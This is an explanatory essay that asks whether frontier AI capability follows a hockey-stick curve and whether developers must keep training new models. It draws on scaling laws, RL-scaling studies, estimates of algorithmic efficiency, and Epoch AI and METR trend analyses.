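# Is frontier AI progress a hockey-stick curve, and must developers keep training new models to keep up?

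## What the claim says and what would make it true

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best general capability available at its release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to their finished frontier models while spending heavily on the next ones. A common justification for the spending is that frontier progress has followed a hockey-stick curve, which runs nearly flat for a long stretch and then bends sharply upward. According to this argument, a company must keep training new models because if it relied on the ones it already has, its customers would soon leave for something much better.

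The statement combines two claims, one about the shape of the curve of AI progress and one about what makes good business, and either could be true without the other.

### Building a model and paying for it

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The model, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters, predicts the next piece of text or other data, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of these corrections, the developer has a base model, which has learned a great deal about language, facts and code but does not reliably do what a user asks.

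In post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of good answers and on human judgements about which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can score, such as maths problems with known solutions, and training strengthens whatever patterns led to high scores. Developers rely heavily on this method to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024.

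Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and the developer serves the model, which means running it on chips to answer users' requests (also called inference). Each request takes up hardware for some time, so serving costs rise with use, and revenue generally rises with them. The developer pays for training before the model has any customers, and the amount is the same whether the model attracts a thousand users or a billion. Training costs also cover much more than the final run, including staff, small trial models and failed experiments.

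In principle, a developer can recover any development cost by serving the model for long enough. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value fast, because a rival's model or the developer's own successor can make one obsolete within months. They estimate that GPT-5, in its four months as OpenAI's flagship, did not earn back what the company had spent on research just before its release.

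The lag between paying and earning also produces losses that are weak evidence of whether a model is a good product. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Suppose a company has a 50% gross margin and uses half of its compute to serve customers. The revenue from that half pays for all of its compute, so the company can use the other half for research and break even as long as its size stays constant. Now suppose it will need three times as much compute next year, half of which (1.5 times today's total) will serve customers. If it wants to use that same amount for research this year, it needs more compute than it has, even before serving any customers. It has to find the money elsewhere, and it reports a loss even though its models earn a margin.

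### Four assertions in one

The claim about frontier progress and the need to keep training contains four separate assertions:

- (a) The growth rate of frontier capability has risen.
- (b) The gains arrive as large steps from one model to the next.
- (c) Those steps need new training.
- (d) A developer that stops training loses more than it saves.

Different evidence bears on each, but people who argue about the claim often offer evidence for one as if it settled another. For example, a chart of test scores can support (a) but is almost irrelevant to (d). Evidence that bears on (d) includes a company's revenue from its newest model, which doesn't show the shape of the curve.

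### The shape of the curve

A capability could rise in several ways. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies the capability by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. A single change of slope means that growth is exponential throughout, but the doubling time becomes shorter or longer after some date, called the breakpoint.

Growth can also be faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. In hyperbolic growth, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it, the growth rate increases with the quantity that is growing. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. No physical process can do that, so real growth must stop following such a curve at some point. *From AGI to ASI* calls sustained hyperbolic growth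 a strong assumption. People consider it for AI because of a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, and the research yields more and better systems that speed it up further.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) contains a numerical model of such a loop. It measures capability on an index from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for systems that surpass human scientific ability in every domain. The pace of progress equals research productivity multiplied by the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months, so if research kept a constant share of it, compute growth alone would double the pace every year. But productivity also rises with capability. At the top of the index, research goes ten times as fast with the same compute as it did at an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. When developers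 go at full speed, the index takes about 15 months to reach its halfway point and about 3 more to reach the top. That curve is a hockey stick, but it follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurements.

The remaining candidate is the sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, which starts out like an exponential and then flattens. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an epidemic, in which cases multiply until most people have caught the disease and then slow because few people are left to infect. Every exponential must flatten eventually, but as the essay points out, knowing this doesn't let anyone predict when. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which reached its limits and was replaced by a better technology, until the last one had no successor. Someone who announced the end of progress each time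 an engine type leveled off would have been wrong more than once.

Most confusion about hockey-stick curves comes from the chart's axis. Suppose AI systems can handle tasks that take a skilled person 4 minutes, and that this length doubles every 7 months. After 36 months, it reaches about 141 minutes. If the doubling time instead drops to 4 months halfway through, it reaches about 538 minutes.

| Month | Minutes, doubling every 7 months throughout | Minutes, doubling every 4 months after month 18 |
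|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 18 | 24 | 24 |
| 24 | 43 | 67 |
| 30 | 78 | 190 |
| 36 | 141 | 538 |

Only the series in the right-hand column has a bend. But on an ordinary axis, where each minute takes up the same height, the steady series also looks like a hockey stick, because it gains about 20 minutes in the first 18 months and almost 120 in the next 18. If the steady series continues at the same growth rate for another three years, it reaches about 5,000 minutes. The 141 minutes at the top of the old chart are then less than 3% of the way up the new one, in what looks like the flat part, and the apparent bend is years further to the right.

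A logarithmic axis removes the illusion because it gives equal multiples equal height, so going from 4 to 8 takes as much room as going from 70 to 140. The steady series becomes a straight line, while the other becomes two straight lines that meet in a corner at month 18, no matter how long the chart is.

Nobody knows the right axis for AI capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that two popular measures show essentially the same picture with the vertical axis stretched. Progress looks like a fairly straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates one score per model from many benchmarks. It looks exponential on the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, the research institute behind the ECI, takes the logarithm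 of the time horizon to put progress on a roughly linear scale before checking whether it has accelerated.

So (a) needs a named scale before it can be true or false. The evidence for it would then be that a line with a breakpoint fits the scores clearly better than a single straight line, that the steeper slope lasts through many later models, and that the same break appears in measures that don't share test questions. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* currently shows roughly this pattern, with the best ECI score rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. But a steady 14 points a year is a straight line. Progress that sped up once satisfies (a), but it doesn't support the stronger claim that progress is still speeding up, which would require the slope to keep steepening.

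A bend that vanishes on the logarithmic axis, or that rests on a single unusual model, would count against (a). Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, treats an upward curve in benchmark results as the clearest signal and also checks revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of compute. The last three are weaker evidence. Industry revenue, for example, can surge because one company is catching up with another, as he thinks Anthropic did with OpenAI, and then settle back.

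### Steps, and where they come from

Whether gains come in large steps is separate from how fast the trend climbs. At 14 ECI points a year, a developer that releases a model every three months will show steps of 3.5 points on average, and one that releases once a year will show steps of 14. A big jump between two models may therefore only mean that the developer waited a long time. The fair test of (b) is whether a new model beats its predecessor by more than expected for the time between them, on the same tests, under the same conditions and by more than the measurement error. A long run of small updates that add up to the same total would count against (b).

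The choice of scale matters even more here than it does for the trend. The Effective Altruism Forum essay compares two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which have time horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that one version change was a larger advance than all the progress from the dawn of computing up to Opus 4.5, while in doublings it was about 1.3. Few people would accept that the advance was as large as the minutes imply, and the essay gives this as a reason not to treat minutes as units of capability.

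If the steps are real, question (c) is what caused them. "New training" can mean anything from a fresh pretraining run to another round of post-training on an old base, and version names don't reliably show which took place. Sevilla and colleagues count GPT-5's lifespan as ending with GPT-5.2, even though the name suggests a small revision, because GPT-5.2 has a new knowledge cutoff, reportedly uses a new architecture, and might rest on a different base model.

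The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that change one thing at a time. Researchers can put an old and a new model in the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and repeated attempts) and allow both the same compute per task. Whatever gap remains is due to training. Or they can freeze the old model, improve the harness or let it work for longer, and see how close it gets to its successor. If this closes most of the gap, a developer could sell much of the improvement without any further training, which would count against (c). A mixed result seems quite possible, since training may be what lets a model use better tools and extra time.

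### Training to improve and training to keep up

Even if every gain came from new training, a developer would not necessarily have to pay for it. Whether improvement requires new training is a technical question that (a) to (c) are enough to examine, but whether a developer must train to keep up depends on what its rivals do.

*Unit economics vs the singularity*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that customers can easily switch AI providers, so a developer that cannot offer the cheapest model has to offer the best one. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) states the same idea as a theorem, the Red Queen Effect, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place. If the frontier advances at rate g, a market leader that stops investing keeps its model, but the model's capability relative to the frontier shrinks at rate g and its economic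 value decays at the rate δ₀ + δ₁g. The term δ₀ is ordinary depreciation, and δ₁ measures how strongly the advancing frontier erodes the model's value. To hold that value constant, the company must invest at least (δ₀ + δ₁g)/M of its revenue, where M is the marginal productivity of its research spending.

In the earlier example, if the frontier doubles every 7 months, a company that stops training new models has about a 35th of the frontier's capability after three years. If the doubling time drops to 4 months halfway through, it has about a 135th. A hockey stick raises g, so a company that stops falls behind faster. But the theorem holds for any g above zero, with or without a hockey stick.

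The theorem assumes that δ₁ is above zero, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute. Customers whose needs an older model already meets may not care that a better one exists. The theorem also gives the cost of holding value constant without showing that the spending is worthwhile. For (d) to be true, the extra contribution (revenue minus the costs of serving and selling) that a new model brings in or protects must exceed what the developer spends to create the model.

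Evidence for that would be a developer that fell behind and promptly lost customers, or old models whose revenue collapsed when a rival released something better. An old model that kept earning for years would count against it, as would a developer that paused and kept its business. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered came from models less than six months old. That shows that customers move to a new model when there is one, but (d) depends on how many would have left if there had been none, which the figure doesn't show.

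A company can believe that it must train new models and still choose how much to train. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that the company was profitable on inference and would be "a very profitable company" without its training costs. He said OpenAI would always be training the next model, but he thought it could probably turn a profit and stay ahead if it had to. In an interview that Search Engine Journal quotes, he called the aggressive growth in training spending a "bet".

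In the formula, if only one developer stops training new models, g stays roughly where it was, unless that developer was the one advancing the frontier, a case the theorem doesn't cover. If every developer stops, g falls to zero and each company faces only ordinary depreciation. The industry as a whole might therefore be able to do without an expense that no single developer can safely cut. It is uncertain how well the industry could sustain itself on its existing models. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* frames the issue as whether each new level of capability brings its own wave of adoption, so that further revenue growth depends on further steps, or whether demand for frontier AI in general simply saturates.

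## What scaling laws predict about the returns to more training

A developer can estimate a large model's error before paying to train it. It trains a series of small models, fits a curve to how their error falls with size, and extends the curve to the size it can afford. These curves, called scaling laws, are the main theoretical reason to expect gains from further training, and developers can also use them to estimate what those gains will cost.

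### Pretraining

In pretraining, the error is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss follows a power law, which means that multiplying an input such as compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. The exponent for compute was about 0.050, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and to add training data only slowly.

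Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that following this advice wasted compute. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same number of tokens and the same training schedule for every model, which distorted the comparison between adding data and adding parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same amount of compute, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, and it costs less to serve because it is a quarter of the size.

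They summarised their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how fast they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

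Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. At the best split, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). If we put these into the formula, both shrinking terms fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published values of α and β, that exponent is about −0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, the part above E.

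The published constants were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. It found that the program searching for the best constants in 2022 had stopped too early, and that rounding had made the fit worse. The old constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new fit gives about 20, in line with the 20 used to train Chinchilla. The new values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

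Under the corrected values, ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, compared with about 90 times under the 2022 values. The table starts from Chinchilla and uses the corrected values.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
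| 10 | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each row uses ten times the compute of the row above, and its gain is about a third smaller. Equal percentage gains therefore require exponentially growing compute. If a developer multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, the formula predicts that the reducible loss will fall by the same percentage every year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with no upward bend.

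The bottom row is also far beyond anything Hoffmann and colleagues tested. That model would have about 2.4 trillion parameters and train on 40 trillion tokens, while the largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters. The formula also assumes that the model sees each piece of text only once, and it ignores a slight curvature that the researchers noticed even within the range they tested.

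### How smooth loss can produce abrupt results

In the table, a thousand times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 6%. But a small change in error can make a large difference in whether a model finishes a task, which is what customers pay for.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9%, it finishes in 90%. The longest task it completes half the time grows from about 14 steps to 69 and then to 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can handle. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses synthetic tasks to measure how well models carry out many steps in a row. Real tasks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because a model can notice and fix a mistake, or make one that leads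 to several more.

If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, ten times the compute would let models manage tasks about 50% longer, and doubling the length would take about 49 times the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that frontier progress has corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon about every five months. No developer can multiply its compute by 49 every five months. So either the errors that ruin long tasks fall much faster than the loss does, or much of the gain on long tasks comes from something other than bigger pretraining runs, and both seem likely.

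All-or-nothing scoring is also central to the dispute over emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. If such abilities were common, a routine increase in compute might bring a sudden leap in capability.

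Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a test marks a five-digit answer as correct only when every digit is right, a model's score will rise from 3% to 33% to 77% as its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that the three researchers replotted published results using continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real discontinuities could exist. It also reports discontinuous behaviour in small models, even with continuous measures of what happens inside them.

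The dispute may hardly matter to a customer, since a sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong, but it matters more for the shape of the overall curve. A jump on one test barely moves an average over dozens of tests, and scores on different tests jump at different times. The whole frontier would bend upward in this way only if many tasks crossed their thresholds at about the same time.

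### Reinforcement learning

Researchers who study reinforcement learning (RL) usually track the pass rate, the share of attempts at a set of test problems that succeed. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten eventually. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) on training runs, and described the results with an S-shaped formula:

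R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after the model has trained with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which training has delivered half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. A and B are different from the A and B in the pretraining formula. If B is 1, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 times the compute. Only 10% of the gain then remains, and using another 81 times the compute adds slightly less than that.

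In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The pass rate followed the prediction closely. That makes RL look about as predictable as pretraining, at least for one model on maths problems.

The ceiling depends on the training method. It rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the researchers computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. Other choices, such as the order of the training problems, mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. So a developer near the top of one S-curve can start on a higher one by changing the method or the base model, but not by using more compute with the old method. Small trials can mislead, because some methods that looked better at low compute turned out worse at high compute.

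Experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) make the ceiling less certain. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on maths problems and on a mix of maths and code. They fitted both an S-curve and a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed range well, so a developer can't tell from the fit alone whether a ceiling is close.

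Returns to more training can be predictable but small. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In one, giving the model 100 times as much compute per answer raises its score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%. In the other, using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) raises the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A chart for o3, a later OpenAI model, shows a similar slope, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

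Ord nonetheless thinks that scaling up RL was well worth the compute at first, because developers started from so little. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If a developer raises RL from 1% to 10% of its pretraining compute, total training compute grows by only about 9%. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's Grok 4 appears to have reached that level of RL compute, based on a chart the company showed in July 2025.

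Each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord estimates that a comparable jump from RL alone would take about a million times as much RL compute, which no developer could afford once RL is a large part of the budget. In October 2025 he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability before cheap RL scaling ended.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is a direct reply, objecting that OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, that the charts have few data points, and that better methods can change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe has more than twice the slope of an older method on comparable tests, although at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed, so Ord's 10,000 times becomes 100 times. Epoch AI also points out that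 RL lets models do tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of compute per answer.

The objections weaken Ord's exchange rate more than his point that RL compute started from a small base. Whatever the slope, a developer can increase RL spending tenfold several times before it adds much to the total cost of training, but can't keep doing so once RL makes up half of that total. RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Increases of that size should be much rarer from now on.

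### Matching a model with less compute

The scaling laws above apply to a fixed training method. When methods or data improve, a developer needs less compute to reach the same result. Researchers measure this as algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The main estimates are about 3, 6, and 16 to 60, and they differ partly because researchers measured different things.

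The lowest figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took more than 200 results on two text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023 and fitted scaling laws that allow for better methods over time. The compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, falling by a factor of nearly 3 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor between about 5 and just under 2. The data cover only pretraining, so they exclude gains from reasoning training.

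The estimate of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which scores models by the same method as the ECI but on a different scale. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure the effect of compute alone, since models in the same family share a training recipe. They subtracted that effect from the progress at the frontier and attributed the rest to better algorithms and data. Their estimates ranged from 1 to 50 across the three families.

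MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress more directly. For each level of capability, its author found the least training compute that any model had used to reach that level by a given date, and fitted a line to the points. The data cover 2023 to 2025 and include gains from post-training. The median estimate across levels is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 each year, and a weighted average gives a factor of about 60.

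Some of those lines have only two or three points, and the results are erratic, with a factor of about 2 a year at one level and almost 30,000 at another. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic added that developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to serving. The author forecasts a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

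The MIRI figure also measures only catch-up, meaning how fast others can match a result that someone has already achieved. Followers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation, and they know that the target is achievable. A developer at the frontier has neither advantage, so a factor of 60 doesn't mean that the frontier advances as if everyone's compute had grown 60-fold.

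Catch-up does, though, threaten a company that wants to keep earning money from its existing model. If training a model took $100 million of compute, the compute to match it would cost roughly the following.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million |
| 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| 16 times | $6.3 million | $0.4 million |
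| 60 times | $1.7 million | $0.03 million |

These figures leave out falling chip prices, which would lower them further, and the costs of staff, data and failed experiments, which would raise them. I wouldn't put much weight on the bottom right-hand corner. But even on the lowest estimate, rivals can match a two-year-old model with about a ninth of the compute originally used to train it. A developer that stopped training would therefore face competition from cheaper models that match its own, as well as from better ones.

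The source of the efficiency gains is less clear. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer that language models use today. Most of the remainder comes from the new balance between model size and training data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Progress of this kind comes in rare, large steps separated by long periods of minor refinement.

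The transformer's advantage also depends on scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these results and reports that the transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. At 10^23 operations the factor would exceed 20,000, but that figure extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond small experiments. If the pattern holds, some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas comes from growing compute, which lets developers get more out of a few old ideas.

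Epoch AI's reviewer thinks better data explains much of the rest, partly because capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The reviewer's best guess is that efficiency, including post-training, improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

### What a bend would take

By Ho and colleagues' figures, frontier capability rose by 0.55 of their units a year, and better algorithms and data would have delivered about 0.3 of that with constant compute. Given their estimate of how capability rises with compute, the remaining 0.25 implies that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Efficiency also improved sixfold a year, so developers were in effect multiplying their compute by about 27 every year. That figure is rough because the efficiency estimate is so uncertain, but growth at any constant rate gives a straight line on a capability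 scale like theirs.

Progress can follow a steeper curve if the inputs grow faster. RL did this for a while, since developers could multiply a very small RL budget by ten with each new model. This probably helps explain the acceleration around 2024, which Ho and colleagues link to reasoning models. But once RL takes up a large share of training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, and the curve should become less steep unless something else speeds up.

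New methods can also make the curve steeper if their advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's seems to, and the effect lasts for as long as developers keep adding compute. A method that saves the same proportion of compute at every scale raises the curve once without changing its slope. If AI systems start to find methods faster than people do, even these one-off improvements could add up to a steeper trend.

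The remaining possibility is that a fall in error of the same size starts to add more useful work than it used to, as it does when models become reliable enough for long tasks. A time-horizon or revenue chart could then bend upward even though the loss keeps falling at its old rate and nothing new happens in training.

Without one of these changes, the laws predict roughly steady progress, and only for developers that keep increasing their inputs. Repeating a pretraining run with the same compute and recipe would produce about the same loss. Better algorithms and data can improve the result, but customers generally benefit only after the developer trains a new model or trains an old one further.

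## What the capability trend lines show

If scaling laws are a good guide, frontier progress should be fairly steady, with a change of pace when developers find something new to scale up. This can be checked against two long-running measures of real models, Epoch AI's ECI and the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Both trend lines got steeper in 2024. It is much less clear whether they have steepened again since then.

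### One score from many tests

A single benchmark can compare frontier models only for a short time. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one if both score 100%. To track progress over years, Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale.

The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. In the standard form, the predicted score is

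σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model 4 units above the difficulty scores 98%, and one 6 units above scores 99.8%, so this benchmark barely separates the two. On a benchmark 4 units harder, the same models score 50% and 88%. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the known scores. The ability estimates are comparable even for two models that never took the same test, provided that other models took both tests or link them through a chain of shared tests.

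The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162. The 90% interval around a recent frontier score is usually about 3 points either way. The index also has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks, since developers can tune a model to particular tests and few of the tests resemble messy real work.

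### Difficulty in human time

METR's scale does have a unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals attempt the tasks with the same instructions as the models, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It uses estimates for tasks without such times, including all but 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more.

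Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve to that model's results, which METR (2026) gives as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Real curves can be shallower. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster.

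The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes people, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores. Because ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, steady gains in ability appear as exponential growth in the horizon in minutes.

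### Eight curves and four measures

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon. The third was an item-response index that Epoch built from several maths benchmarks, including competition problems and the much harder FrontierMath. The fourth was a similar index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools.

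Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score and t is time in years.

| Curve | Form | What happens to the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Stays the same |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant on each line, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two lines with a breakpoint | Changes at most once |
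| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

On METR's measure, which is already a logarithm, an exponential would mean that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

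A more flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better, even if it only fits the noise. Epoch AI therefore ranked the curves by how well they predicted scores that weren't used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones, then added one observation at a time and repeated the process through the rest of the data (expanding-window cross-validation). Epoch AI measured errors up to 12 months ahead, but decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly on predictions up to 6 months ahead. A shorter period would hardly be forecasting, and a longer one would leave few predictions to check.

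The choice of models can also create a bend. If developers start to release small updates more often, there are more points on the chart, and progress can look faster than it was. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to guard against this:

- only models that set a record when they came out
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
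- the best score available on each day
- a daily series with straight lines drawn between records.

Its main conclusions were the same with all four.

Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's horizon and the maths index. Across all three, the best predictor was whether a model was a reasoning model. Reasoning models made a one-off jump above the non-reasoning trend and then improved two to three times as fast. This fits the previous section's account, in which reinforcement learning gave developers a small budget that they could multiply quickly. But it doesn't isolate the cause, because developers started to use more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and explicit reasoning text within the same few months, and Epoch AI's "reasoning" label covers all three.

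The ranking of the curves was also close. Epoch AI dropped single models, or blocks containing a tenth of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would rank first. On each measure, several curves whose slope keeps rising did about as well as the top-ranked curve. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against a single straight line than for two straight lines over a smoothly steepening curve.

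### Where progress did not speed up

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. Developers may not have trained their models for the benchmark's restricted setting, in which a model can't run tools or keep trying. Or progress may have accelerated, but the acceleration is hard to detect because the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era.

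The exception matters because the other three measures lean heavily on maths and programming, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without a clear right answer. The measures also aren't fully independent, since the maths index and the ECI both use benchmark results from Epoch AI's database.

METR's latest work gives some support to the warning. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

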